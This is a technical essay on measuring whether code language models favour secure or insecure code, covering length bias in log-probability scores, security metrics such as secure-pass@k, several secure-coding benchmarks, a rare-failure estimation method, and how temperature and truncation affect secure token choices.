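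However, dividing by length can overcorrect. Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* that average log-probability favours text with long reasoning steps. The first token of a step is usually hard to predict and the rest are easier, so a longer step averages its improbable start over more tokens. In one of their examples, an 8-token step averages −2.15 per token and a 67-token step averages −0.41, although both start with a very improbable token. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in *LBR*, which studies models that recommend products by generating their titles. Summed scores favoured short titles, and dividing by length shifted the bias to long ones, which contain more tokens that are nearly certain given the start of the title.

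Code has many such tokens, including closing brackets, repeated variable names and `return NULL;`. Suppose that a vulnerable snippet has 20 tokens and a summed log-probability of −20 nats, which gives a perplexity of 2.72. The fix inserts a check of 15 tokens. The first has a log-probability of −4 nats, a probability of under 2%, and the other 14 have −0.2 nats each. If the log-probabilities of the original tokens don't change, the secure version totals −26.8 nats over 35 tokens, a perplexity of 2.15. The secure version therefore has the lower perplexity, even though the model would almost never have started the check at that point.

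### A pair of equal length

One pair in the paper avoids the length problem. It comes from NumPy, a Python library for numerical computing that is partly written in C. The vulnerable function handles a special case and returns before it has checked the number of dimensions, `nd`, against NumPy's limit. The fix moves the check to the top. In simplified form:

```c
/* insecure order */
if (descr->subarray) { /* handle it */ return ret; }
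if (nd > NPY_MAXDIMS) { /* raise error */ return NULL; }

/* secure order */
if (nd > NPY_MAXDIMS) { /* raise error */ return NULL; }
if (descr->subarray) { /* handle it */ return ret; }
```

DeepSeek-Coder assigns the insecure version a summed log-probability of −300.22 and a perplexity of 4.98, and the secure version −305.13 and 5.11. Dividing the magnitude of each sum by the natural logarithm of the perplexity gives about 187 tokens for both versions, so the gap of 4.91 nats is not due to length. Since e^4.91 is about 136, the model assigns the insecure version about 136 times the probability of the secure one.

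This is evidence of a preference, but weaker evidence than the odds suggest. The gap averages 0.026 nats per token. Melo and colleagues ran the models with weights rounded to 4 bits, and they acknowledge that small effects may partly reflect the rounding. They also report only totals for the pair, so the 4.91 nats could come from the choice of which block to write first or from small differences in the tokens that follow. They chose this pair to illustrate their finding, so it is weak evidence about equal-length pairs in general.

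The odds also compare two exact texts that the model would practically never write. A log-probability of −300 nats is a probability of about 10 to the power −130. The 136-to-1 odds would predict the model's behaviour only if it had to choose between these two texts.

### Why the higher total does not determine the output

Greedy decoding compares single tokens and never computes the total score for a program, so a model that gives the insecure version a higher total won't necessarily write it. Melo and colleagues claim that it will when they argue that the summed score matters most.

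Suppose the secure version begins with a token of probability 0.6 and then needs 20 more tokens at 0.9 each, while the insecure version begins with a token of probability 0.4 and needs only one more at 0.9. The secure version has a probability of about 0.07 and the insecure version 0.36, so the insecure version is about five times as probable and has the higher summed score. Greedy decoding still produces the secure version, because 0.6 is more than 0.4 and each later token is also the most probable at its position.

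In most real cases, greedy decoding would produce neither the secure nor the insecure version. A perplexity of about 5, as in the NumPy example, means that the typical token had a probability of about 0.2, and human-written code with many such tokens is very unlikely to match the model's first choice at every token. Unlike greedy decoding, beam search compares the total probabilities of candidate sequences, so a bias towards short programs is more relevant there.

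### Comparing probabilities at the decision point

A better comparison starts from where the two versions part. Let c be the text they share, s the first token of the secure continuation and v the first token of the insecure one. The difference between the two sums splits into two parts:

log P(secure) − log P(insecure) = [log P(s | c) − log P(v | c)] + [difference over all later tokens]

The first bracket measures the choice between the two versions, and the second mostly measures how long and how predictable the rest of each version is. In the YAML example, where `safe` has probability 0.25 and `load` has 0.70, the first bracket is −1.03 nats, or odds of 2.8 to 1 for `load`. Code later in either version doesn't change that number. A greedy decoder also acts on it when choosing between `safe` and `load`.

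*Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) uses a similar calculation to find the likely error in a piece of code. For each position, it subtracts the probability of the actual token from the probability of the model's first choice. In its example, the code contains `==`, but the model gave `==` a probability of 0.01 and `!=` a probability of 0.95. Averaging over the whole line would make this difference harder to see.

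*Learn from Your Mistakes* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for decision points in large amounts of code, calls them "CWE risk nodes" and uses them to train models. When code copies a string in C, for example, the risk node comes just before the function name, where the model could choose `strcpy`, which copies without checking the size of the destination, or `strncpy`, which takes a limit. A language model marked the risk nodes in 1,353 patched C and C++ functions. On a sample of these, its agreement with human security experts was 0.86 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

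In the C example, many vocabularies would split both function names after a shared fragment such as `str`, so the position to compare may be inside the name. The probabilities there also reflect only one choice, and a program may need several correct choices to be safe. For example, a programmer can choose `strncpy` and still pass it the wrong limit.

The method works best for the local choices that Sternfeld and colleagues distinguish from missing guards. It works badly for missing guards because they have no single position where the probability can be measured.

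### Comparing sets of programs

What a user wants to know is the probability that the program will be secure, whatever its wording. That requires adding up many texts. Let S be the set of all programs that do the job securely and V the set of all programs that do the job but contain the weakness. The probability of each set, given a prompt x, is

P(S | x) = Σ P(y | x) over all programs y in S

P(V | x) = Σ P(y | x) over all programs y in V

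and the useful comparison is between these two totals.

Comparing one secure version with one insecure version can give a different answer from comparing the total probability of all secure versions with that of all insecure ones. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem for multiple-choice questions. If "computer" is the listed answer and the model also gives a high probability to "PC", the two words split the probability of the same idea, and the listed answer gets only part of it. Probability is split in the same way when there are several good ways to write a secure program, or several ways to write an insecure one.

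Here are some invented probabilities for complete calls in the YAML example, consistent with 0.70 for `load` and 0.25 for `safe`:

| Call | Probability |
|---|---|
| `yaml.load(blob)` | 0.40 |
| `yaml.safe_load(blob)` | 0.22 |
| `yaml.load(blob, Loader=yaml.SafeLoader)` | 0.12 |
| `yaml.load(blob, Loader=yaml.Loader)` | 0.07 |
| everything else | 0.19 |

The secure call `safe_load(blob)` is about three times as probable as the call that names `yaml.Loader`, but the odds at the first token are 2.8 to 1 for `load`. The total probabilities of secure and insecure code depend on the PyYAML version, although the model's probability for each call stays the same. With versions older than 5.1, the bare call is exploitable, so the insecure set has a probability of 0.47 and the secure set 0.34. From version 6.0 on, the bare call raises an error because it doesn't name a loader, so it belongs to neither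 set and the insecure set's probability falls to 0.07.

*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a condition under which comparing the probabilities of two single texts is reliable. If all other texts together have less probability than the gap between the two, they cannot reverse the ranking. This condition can hold for a short call, but it fails for the NumPy pair because almost all of the probability lies on other texts.

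Nobody can list every secure program, but one can estimate P(S | x) by drawing many programs at temperature 1 without truncation, testing each one, and taking the share that is working and secure. This handles missing checks as well as dangerous calls, because a test of the finished program doesn't depend on where the check is. Unlike pair scoring, this method requires generating and judging programs.

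### Buggy code used to look less natural

The claim that models favour vulnerable code seems to contradict older research. *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code* (Ray, Hellendoorn and colleagues, 2015) studied 8,296 bug-fix commits from ten Java projects, using a simple model that predicts each token from the few tokens around it and from the rest of the file. Buggy lines were harder to predict than other lines. In commits that removed at most five lines, the fix lowered the average surprise by about 1.2 bits per token (0.85 nats). The drop was about half a bit across commits that removed up to 30 lines, perhaps because many lines in a large fix are not themselves wrong.

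One of their examples resembles a security fix. The search library Lucene created a directory without checking whether the operation had succeeded. The fix put the call inside an `if` and added an error, which lowered the average surprise from 9.21 to 5.34 bits per token. But the original line has about 6 tokens and the fix has at least 16, so the total surprise rose from about 55 bits to more than 85. Comparing totals would therefore make the buggy version look more probable.

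The two studies mostly agree when they use the same score. Ray and colleagues measured surprise per token and found that fixes looked more natural. Melo and colleagues found the same in about 75% of their pairs when they measured perplexity, which is also based on average surprise per token. The disagreement comes from summing surprise over all tokens instead of averaging it.

Later work with larger models agreed with the 2015 result. *Practical Program Repair in the Era of Large Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) found that, among patches that models had written for known bugs, correct patches had lower average surprise than patches that failed the tests. Ranking by total surprise worked slightly better than ranking by the average. The paper suggests this is because the total favours short patches, which program-repair tools have long preferred. A preference for short code can therefore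 help when one wrong line needs changing, but hurt when the code needs an additional check. Average surprise also carries some information about security. In the SPLASH experiments, picking the least surprising of several samples gave secure code 64.7% of the time, against 54.0% for a random pick.

These tendencies have many exceptions. Ray and colleagues describe a bug in which a programmer copied a line and forgot to change `maxChunkSize` to `maxHeaderSize`. The wrong line was familiar because it repeated existing code, and fixing it raised the surprise by 5.75 bits per token. Yang, Kolak and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Unnaturalness for Automated Program Repair*, warn that a model may prefer a subtly wrong solution spread over several readable lines to a correct but dense single line. Many insecure programs are wrong in this way, since they are conventional code with one thing left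 out.

In *Model See, Model Do?*, Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) extend the comparison to more recent models and link it to training data. They took 16,899 one-statement Java bugs and their fixes and scored only the statement that differs, given the same preceding code. They also checked whether each version appeared in The Stack v2, which supplied StarCoder2's training data. StarCoder2-7B gave the fix lower perplexity than the bug in 62% of pairs when only the fix was in the collection, 57% when neither version was, and 44% when only the bug was. This is fairly good evidence that exposure affects which version a model favours, as the frequency argument implies, and that something other than exact repetition also makes correct code more likely.

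Their other scores give different results. In the pairs where the model had seen only the bug, the average token probability favours the fix in only 38% of cases, while the lowest token probability favours it in 78%. They take the lowest probability as a sign of learned correctness, but it favours the fix less often (68%) when the model had seen only the fix, which is strange for a measure of correctness. Length may again be the reason, since a longer statement has more chances to contain an improbable token and the fix is more often the longer version in that group.

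Al-Kaswan and colleagues then had the models generate the statement five times for each pair. In every group, including those where perplexity favoured the fix, the output matched the bug far more often than the fix. They suggest that a model can favour the fix but lose that preference in sampling. A simpler possible explanation is that they counted only exact matches. Before temperature and truncation are applied, the chance of an exact match is the probability of that one text, which the summed score already measures, and a correct fix worded differently would count as neither version.

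## Measuring how often a model writes insecure code

Pair scores only approximate how often users receive insecure code. Generating many programs and testing each one measures this directly, but the result depends on both the model and the decoder. Published studies sample at temperatures from 0.2 to 1, and some use the model provider's settings, so small differences between the rates they report mean little.

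### Counting programs that work and are secure

The usual measure of programming ability is pass@k, which the Codex paper defined. A tester generates n programs for a task and counts the c programs that pass the unit tests. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k programs, drawn at random from the n, passes:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, so the fraction is the probability that all k programs fail. Fu and colleagues added two metrics for security. If s of the programs pass both the unit tests and a security check, then

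secure-pass@k = 1 − C(n − s, k) / C(n, k)

secure@k-pass = 1 − C(c − s, k) / C(c, k)

Secure-pass@k is the chance that k attempts include at least one program that works and is secure. Secure@k-pass is the chance that at least one of k working programs is secure. A benchmark's score is the average over its tasks.

Suppose a model writes ten programs for one task. Four are identical copies of a program that works but is insecure. Two others work and are secure. Three contain nothing but comments, and one does not compile. Then c = 6 and s = 2:

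| Metric | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 6/10 | 0.60 |
| secure-pass@1 | 2/10 | 0.20 |
| secure@1-pass | 2/6 | 0.33 |
| pass@5 | 1 − 0/252 | 1.00 |
| secure-pass@5 | 1 − 56/252 | 0.78 |

A user who generates five programs has a 78% chance of getting at least one good one, but benefits only if they can identify it. For this reason, Manolov, Gao and colleagues (2026) reject the "at least one of k" approach for security in *CIPHER*, a benchmark for cryptographic code. They argue that a developer can find a working program by running the tests, but needs an expert to reliably tell a secure one from an insecure one. Secure-pass@1 is the relevant number for someone who accepts the first answer.

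### Why counting security alone misleads

Earlier studies often counted only security. One of them introduced SVEN, which makes a code model more secure through prefix tuning. This trains a short sequence of vectors placed before the input and leaves the model's own parameters unchanged. The study's security rate is the share of programs that are secure after removing duplicates and programs that don't compile. Applying this to the ten programs above leaves six, assuming that the three comment-only programs differ from each other. Five of the six contain no weakness, so the security rate is 83%, although a user gets a working and secure program only 20% of the time.

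Fu and colleagues found the same problem in practice. They compared a small model, CodeGen, with and without SVEN's prefix, using top-p sampling:

| Metric | CodeGen | CodeGen with SVEN |
|---|---|---|
| Security rate | 53.65% | 71.91% |
| pass@1 | 49.89% | 42.95% |
| secure-pass@1 | 26.07% | 29.14% |

An apparent gain of 18 points shrinks to 3. For a task that involved pinging a web address, one SVEN program consisted entirely of comments. Another task was to greet a user by name on a web page, where the danger is that the name contains a script. SVEN raised the security rate on that task from 22.8% to 100%, but lowered secure-pass@1 from 18% to 4%.

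However, the tuning did make working programs more likely to be secure. The share of all working programs that were secure, calculated as secure-pass@1 divided by pass@1, rose from 52% to 68%. The published values of secure@1-pass are lower, at 41% and 52%, because this metric weights every task equally and scores a task as zero if none of its programs work. This means it partly measures whether the model can do the task. Researchers still use these metrics, for example in *SEEK* (2026), so it helps to check which denominator a reported "secure" percentage uses.

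### Static analysers and attack tests

All of these metrics require deciding whether a program is secure. Fu and colleagues used two static analysers, CodeQL and Sonar, and counted a program as insecure if either flagged it. Their unit tests check only functionality and, by design, pass programs that work but make unsafe calls.

Analysers can miss many weaknesses because of gaps in their rules. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) cites an early benchmark of Copilot's output in which CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18.46% of the programs, while people reading the same programs found it in 73.84%. Analysers also raise false alarms, because they can't show that an attack would succeed.

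The alternative is to attack the program. CWEval, the benchmark that Santos de Moura and colleagues used, has 119 tasks in five programming languages. For each one, the model completes a function from its signature, a comment and a list of imports. One set of tests checks the function's ordinary behaviour, and another runs it on an input designed to trigger a particular weakness. Every task has two reference solutions, one that passes only the ordinary tests and one that passes both sets, so a secure solution is known to exist. BaxBench tests whole web backends in a similar way. It starts the application in a container, tests its functions and then launches exploits against it (*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, 2026).

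A successful attack is strong evidence that a program is insecure, but a failed one doesn't show that it is secure, because the program may be vulnerable to a different input or contain a weakness that nobody wrote a test for. Some weaknesses hardly show in a program's output. Encryption with a predictable key, for instance, still encrypts and decrypts correctly, and an analyser with a suitable rule will find the key more easily than a test will. Attack tests also take a lot of work to write, which keeps benchmarks small. Several weakness types in CWEval have only one or two tasks.

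### Have models become safer?

*Asleep at the Keyboard*, one of the earliest benchmarks, found that about 40% of Copilot's programs were vulnerable. In *From Model to Breach*, Vallez, Sternfeld and colleagues (2025) ran 15 open-weight models on 17 of the benchmark's Python scenarios, with 25 completions each at temperature 0.2. CodeQL flagged between 10.4% and 37.4% of the completions with valid syntax. They conclude that the security of open-weight code models has barely changed in three years.

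The evidence for this is fairly thin. Seventeen scenarios are few, and nobody checked whether the code worked. But the results include six base models alongside their instruction-tuned versions, which gives some idea of what later training does to habits from pre-training:

| Model | Vulnerable, base | Vulnerable, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2-15B | 32.2% | 12.0% |
| CodeGemma-7B | 32.8% | 10.4% |
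| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 28.2% | 11.5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 20.9% | 16.6% |
| CodeLlama-34B | 26.4% | 26.4% |
| CodeLlama-70B | 27.5% | 37.4% |

Instruction tuning cut flagged code by more than half in three models and made one model worse. This fits the view that the effect depends on which responses developers train on. Some of the improvement could come from programs that avoid the weakness by not doing the task, as with SVEN.

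Santos de Moura and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion with better data. They generated 380,800 programs for CWEval, using three successive releases from each of seven model families, five of them open-weight. In every family, the newest flagship has a higher secure-pass@1 than the first. The gap between pass@1 and secure-pass@1, which is the share of all programs that work but are insecure, narrowed in every open-weight family. Among the newest flagships, the gap ranges from 13 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 28 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Gemini model writes working code 94% of the time, so about 66% of its programs both work and are secure.

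CWEval is older than most of these models, so some may have trained on its tasks, which would exaggerate the improvement. *Assessing the Security of Using LLMs for Coding*, a vendor report, finds much less progress. Its average security pass rate for summer 2026 is 56%, about the same as in earlier rounds, although GPT-5.5 reached 68%. Still, the claim that open-weight models have stalled looks wrong for the newer families.

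Some weaknesses, such as log injection, have hardly improved anywhere. If a program writes a user's message to a log without removing line breaks, an attacker can forge log entries. Nearly all working programs from nearly every model had this flaw. Removing line breaks takes one step, so lack of skill is an unlikely explanation. If few programmers take that step, the frequency argument would predict this result, but the study did not examine training data.

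In CWEval's results for the YAML example, about 80% of working Python programs for deserialization tasks were insecure. The prompt imports PyYAML's unsafe `Loader`, and most of the programs the researchers inspected passed it to `yaml.load`. About one in five called `yaml.safe_load` instead, and all of those were secure. In JavaScript, where the YAML loader is safe by default, no working program was insecure. The 80% rate is therefore partly due to the prompt's import of the unsafe loader.

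Library design similarly affects whether programs check signed tokens securely. In Go, 73% of working programs were insecure, mostly because they accepted any algorithm from the expected family. In Python, 4% were insecure, because the library only decodes a token if the programmer specifies the algorithm.

### Cryptography

Cryptographic misuse is hard to measure because a program can run correctly with an insecure setting. In *From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes*, Lu, Spero and colleagues (2026) asked two models for Java programs that use the standard libraries for encryption and secure connections. They found misuse in 36.6% of valid programs from GPT-5.5, with its reasoning turned off, and in 58.5% of those from Llama-3.3-70B. An earlier study of ChatGPT on the same benchmark found about 70%. A program counted as valid if it compiled and used the required library, which is a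 weaker requirement than passing a functional test. The security review was more careful than usual, since the first author read every valid program before looking at the analyser's findings and then re-examined every disagreement.

Lu and colleagues also added descriptions of known mistakes to the prompt. GPT-5.5 then made none of the known mistakes in 1,016 valid programs, so it could avoid them when the prompt described them. The result doesn't show that the programs were secure in general, because the descriptions came from the same list of mistakes that the reviewer checked for.

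The CIPHER results look much worse. Manolov and colleagues wrote 150 Python tasks in three versions: a neutral one, one that asks for good security practice, and one that nudges the model towards a flaw. Their headline range of 56% to 89% vulnerable code combines all three versions. On the neutral prompts, which are closest to ordinary use, the rate ranges from 53.7% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to 90.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Across all seven models it is 74.2%, and asking for security lowers it only to 71.7%.

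These numbers are hard to interpret. The language model GPT-4o judged the programs, and its verdicts were 85.65% accurate in a sample of 210. It could report 58 kinds of flaw, including missing steps, and nobody tested whether the programs worked. A less complete program has less code in which to find a flaw, which might explain why a small model from 2024 has the best score. CIPHER gives good evidence that programs still contain many flaws when the prompt asks for secure code, but weaker evidence about which model is safest.

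### Larger tasks

Secure-pass@1 is lower on larger coding tasks. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) tested leading models in October 2026. The closed models scored 73% to 75% on CWEval's single functions and 56% to 59% on BaxBench's web backends. The strongest open-weight models scored 57% to 69% on CWEval and 40% to 52% on BaxBench.

The results are worse still for agents that work inside existing projects. SusVibes gives them tasks from open-source repositories where programmers once introduced a vulnerability. In a presentation of the benchmark, Zhao reports that the agent with the best functional score solved 57% of the tasks, but only 11.8% securely. *Beyond Passing Tests* shows that the gap persists in newer models, whose pass rates are 38 to 44 percentage points higher on functional tests than on security tests. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026), the best of six frontier agents produced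 working and secure code on 25% of the 450 tasks, which were built from 150 real vulnerabilities.

Checkmarx's *The Weather Report* has had more press attention. Checkmarx sells application security and paid for the study, but an outside researcher, Ilya Kabanov, designed and ran it. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*, reported in July that four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, solved 83% to 95% of the study's 200 tasks but produced working and secure code on only 24% to 36%. In its own summary, however, Checkmarx gives 24% to 36% as the share of working code that was secure. If the summary is right, the share of all tasks with working and secure code is a few points lower.

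Kabanov found that a simple instruction to follow best practice added only 1 to 8 points on repository tasks. Having the model write a threat model first raised the share of answers that were both working and secure to 43–49%, and a security review afterwards raised it to 47–56%, using four to five times as much computing. In several cases the model's plan included the right defence but its code left it out, as in the web-address example from Han and colleagues.

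Reminders can help more than this. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* lists published BaxBench results for Claude Opus 4.5. Without a reminder, 56% of its programs worked and were secure. A generic reminder raised this to 66%. A more specific one gave 69%, but the share of working programs fell from 86% to 81%.

All of these benchmarks select tasks where a security mistake is easy to make. Most everyday code offers fewer opportunities to make one, so a rate of 25% or 60% on these tasks is better suited to comparing models or settings than to estimating how many vulnerabilities a company's codebase contains.

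### Choosing between two versions

A test is easier to run if the model doesn't have to generate code. *TOSSS* (Damie, Makhanu and colleagues, 2026) presents a model with two versions of a real function, one from before a security fix and one from after, and has it answer A or B for the one it prefers. The order is random. The score is the share of pairs in which the model picks the fixed version, so random guessing scores about 0.5. Because the fix determines the correct answer, the test needs neither an analyser nor an attack, and new vulnerabilities can be added to the benchmark automatically.

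On 500 pairs in C and C++, 14 models scored between 0.48 (Mistral Large) and 0.88 (GLM-5), with an average of 0.756. The Java results were similar. A model that identified the secure version in a share r of the pairs and chose at random in the rest would score r + (1 − r)/2, so an average of 0.756 corresponds to identifying it in about half of the pairs. Asking explicitly for the more secure version raised the average by only 0.02 to 0.03, and it lowered the score of Codestral, a model specialised for code.

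Damie and colleagues regard selection as a prerequisite for secure generation, because a model that can't recognise the secure version is unlikely to write it. This seems too strong. A model can write `yaml.safe_load` because it is the usual call in that context, without being able to recognise or explain the danger of the insecure alternative.

The larger problem is that a model can pick the secure version from a pair and still write insecure code. One pair comes from MiniUPnP, a networking program, where the fix adds `src != NULL` to a condition before copying memory. Comparing the two versions draws attention to the missing check, but a model writing the function from scratch has to include the check without that hint. A model that simply picked the version with more checks would also score well, because fixes so often add one. Many of these fixes were also public before the models were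 trained, so the answers may have been in the training data.

A TOSSS score is based on the single letter a model gives to choose between two versions of the code, so unlike the pair scores of Melo and colleagues, it doesn't depend on the probability the model assigns to the code itself. The high scores suggest that many current models have security knowledge that could help in reviewing code, but they don't measure how often the models use it when writing code.

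### Estimating rare failures

Once a model rarely writes insecure code, measuring the rate by counting failures takes many samples. If 2,000 programs contain no failures, the true rate is probably below about 0.15% (the 95% upper limit is roughly 3/n for n programs), but it could be 0.1% or 0.001%. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) proposes making the failure common, counting how often it then occurs, and calculating the original rate from that count.

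Their main example is a Python function that compares two secret tokens. The obvious code, `expected == supplied`, gives the right answer, but the time it takes can reveal how much of a guess was correct. The secure version, `hmac.compare_digest(expected, supplied)`, avoids this leak. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, to use the secure version. Both the original and the fine-tuned model fail so rarely that 2,000 attempts typically show no failures. Measuring the two rates directly took a few hundred thousand attempts.

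ALE uses the change that fine-tuning made. For each possible next token u, let d(u) be its log-probability in the original model minus its log-probability in the fine-tuned one. Tokens that fine-tuning suppressed have a positive d. ALE then samples from a family of artificial models:

log p_α(u) = log p_original(u) + α × d(u) − log Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. At α = −1 this is the fine-tuned model, and at α = 0 the original. Above 0, it reverses the fine-tuning and keeps going in the same direction, so the suppressed failure becomes more common.

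Suppose, with invented numbers, that a single token decides between the two comparisons, and that fine-tuning cuts the probability of the insecure one from 0.1% to 0.01%. Each step of α then multiplies the odds of failure by about 10:

| α | Model | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | fine-tuned | 0.01% |
| 0 | original | 0.1% |
| 1 | amplified | 1% |
| 2 | amplified | 9% |
| 3 | amplified | 50% |

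The logarithm of the failure rate rises in a nearly straight line as α increases, then bends because a rate can't exceed 100%. Extending the line backwards from α = 1 gives 0.0104% for the fine-tuned model, which is almost exact. Extending it from α = 2 gives 0.017%, which is too high because the line has begun to bend. But 1,000 samples contain only about 10 failures at α = 1, compared with 91 at α = 2. It is therefore best to measure at the largest α before the bend.

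To find that place, ALE measures how far each amplified model's outputs have moved from the original's. This requires sampling but no security verdicts. It then draws one batch of 1,024 programs at the chosen value, α*, and has a parser or test label the failures. The batch gives the failure rate at α*, and the token probabilities of the failing programs give the slope of the line:

slope = average over failures of Σₜ [d(yₜ) − mean of d at position t]

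where yₜ is the token the program contains at position t, and the mean is over all possible tokens, weighted by their probability in the amplified model. A large slope means that the failing programs become more probable quickly as α rises. The estimate for any other value β is

P(β) ≈ P(α*) × exp((β − α*) × slope)

In the token-comparison example, ALE chose α* = 4.5, where one batch contained 124 failures.

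Reichherzer and colleagues checked 41 such estimates against direct counts, including some for function-writing tasks from CWEval. Of these, 37 were within a factor of three, and the typical error was a factor of about 1.4. That is accurate enough to detect a tenfold drop from a failure rate of one in 10,000 after fine-tuning, but not a drop of one fifth. One of the worst misses was on a deserialization task, where the estimate was about an eighth of the direct count, though that count was based on only eight failures. Another estimate was five times too high.

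Another estimate from the same batch reweights each failing program by its probability in the target model and doesn't assume a straight line. It works well when the amplified model fails in the same way as the target model. On one CWEval task, none of the target model's failing programs appeared in the amplified batch, and reweighting gave about 1% of the true rate. The straight-line estimate was only 31% too high.

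So far the evidence covers one 8-billion-parameter model, short programs and fixed prompts. ALE also needs the model's complete next-token probabilities from before and after fine-tuning. Developers have these for their own models, and anyone can get them for an open-weight pair, but customers of a closed model usually can't get them.

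## What temperature and truncation do to a secure minority option

Temperature and truncation are the most common decoder settings, and a user can change them without retraining the model. Both act on one next-token distribution at a time, so simple arithmetic is enough to calculate their effect on a secure option at a decision point.

### Two options

Suppose that only two tokens are possible at a decision point and that the secure one has probability p. Dividing the logits by T has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling, so the secure token's probability at temperature T is

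p_T = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^(1/T))

| Temperature | Secure token starts at 0.3 | Secure token starts at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 0% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 1.4% | 98.6% |
| 0.5 | 15.5% | 84.5% |
| 1 | 30% | 70% |
| 2 | 39.6% | 60.4% |

If p is below one half, (1 − p)/p is greater than 1, and so is any positive power of it. The denominator is then greater than 2, so p_T stays below one half at every temperature. Temperature divides the log-odds between the two tokens by a positive number, T, which changes the size of the log-odds but never which token is more likely.

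For the same reason, raising the temperature makes the output less secure when the secure token is already the most likely one. If the secure token had a probability of 0.3 in half of a benchmark's tasks and 0.7 in the other half, the benchmark would score 50% at every temperature, including 0. Whether higher temperatures appear to make code more secure therefore depends partly on which tasks are tested.

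Default temperatures alone can change how often a secure minority option appears. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, lists defaults, as of July 2026, of 0.6 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 0.8 for the inference engine llama.cpp, and 1.0 in the API references of OpenAI and Anthropic. Mistral's model cards suggest 0.15. A secure option to which the model assigns 30% probability would appear in about 0.4% of samples at 0.15, 20% at 0.6, 26% at 0.8, and 30% at 1.0.

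Real vocabularies have many more than two tokens, which makes high temperatures less useful than the table suggests. In the YAML example, `load` has probability 0.70, `safe` has 0.25, and the remaining 0.05 is split equally among, say, 1,000 other tokens. At T = 2, `load` falls to 10% and `safe` to 6%, while the other tokens together rise to 84%. The odds of `safe` relative to `load` have improved, but the decoder usually writes neither. In this example, no temperature raises `safe` much above its original 25%.

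### Many wordings

When the secure version can be written in several ways, raising the temperature can push the secure share above one half. Suppose there is one insecure form with probability 0.30 and seven secure forms with probability 0.10 each, all starting with different tokens. Greedy decoding always writes the insecure form, even though secure code is more likely overall. At T = 0.5, squaring the probabilities gives 0.09 for the insecure form and 7 × 0.01 = 0.07 for the secure ones, so the secure share is 0.07/0.16, or 43.75%. The share passes one half at about T = 0.56 and reaches 70% at T = 1 and 80% at T = 2.

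A split like this is one way a higher temperature could produce the security gain that Lee and colleagues measured. If there is one secure form and many insecure ones, raising the temperature favours the insecure group instead.

The result also depends on where the eight forms first differ. If all seven secure forms begin with the same token, that token has probability 0.70, greedy decoding picks it, and the secure share at T = 0.5 is 84.5% instead of 43.75%. The eight complete forms have the same probabilities in both cases. Because decoders apply temperature to each token rather than to whole programs, the total probability of the secure programs isn't enough to predict the effect of a temperature change.

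Missing checks are more sensitive to temperature. In the earlier example, the model has a 5% chance of starting a needed check at each of ten lines, so about 40% of programs contain the check at T = 1. If each line is a choice between two options, the chance per line falls to 0.28% at T = 0.5, and fewer than 3% of programs contain the check. At T = 2, the chance per line rises to 19%, and 87% of programs would contain the check, if code written at that temperature still worked.

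### What truncation removes

Suppose the insecure token has probability 0.96 and the secure one 0.04. Top-p sampling at p = 0.95 discards the secure token because the insecure token reaches the threshold alone. Drawing many programs and picking the best will therefore never produce the secure choice, whereas 100 samples without truncation would include it at least once about 98% of the time.

Other truncation rules use different cutoffs. Top-k with k = 50 would keep the secure token. Min-p keeps every token that has at least a fixed fraction of the top token's probability. With the fraction set to 0.05, it would also discard the secure token, whose probability is about 0.042 times the top token's (0.04/0.96).

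The effect of top-p also depends on whether the software applies it before or after temperature. The inference engines vLLM and SGLang and the Hugging Face library apply temperature first, while llama.cpp truncates first by default, according to Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*. When temperature comes first, a low temperature makes top-p stricter, because the favourite has already grown by the time top-p adds up the probabilities. With two options and p = 0.95, the secure token survives only if its original probability is above these values:

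| Temperature, applied first | Secure token needs more than |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 5.0% |
| 0.8 | 8.7% |
| 0.5 | 18.7% |
| 0.2 | 35.7% |

vLLM applies temperature before top-p truncation, so at T = 0.2 and top-p 0.95 it never samples a secure option whose original probability is 0.3. Temperature alone would reduce that option's probability to 1.4%, and it stays at 1.4% in software that truncates first.

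Above T = 1, applying temperature first has the opposite effect. The 4% option re-enters the set at about T = 1.08 and reaches 17% at T = 2, but improbable tokens of every other kind return as well. Across ten models, Roush and colleagues found that top-p with p = 0.9 kept a median of 2 tokens per step at T = 1 and about 90,000 at T = 2.

In the YAML example with 1,000 other tokens, applying a temperature of 2 and then top-p 0.9 keeps nearly 900 tokens and leaves `safe` with under 7% of the probability. Truncating first would keep only `load` and `safe`, and a temperature of 2 would then give `safe` 37%. Raising the temperature to reach a minority option therefore works better after truncation, provided that the option survives truncation at T = 1.

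La Rosa found that reversing the order changed accuracy by at most 4 points at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0. Those tests used school mathematics and multiple-choice questions, where most answers don't depend on one rare token, so they are weak evidence of how the order affects a secure option near the cut-off.

### The cost in the rest of the program

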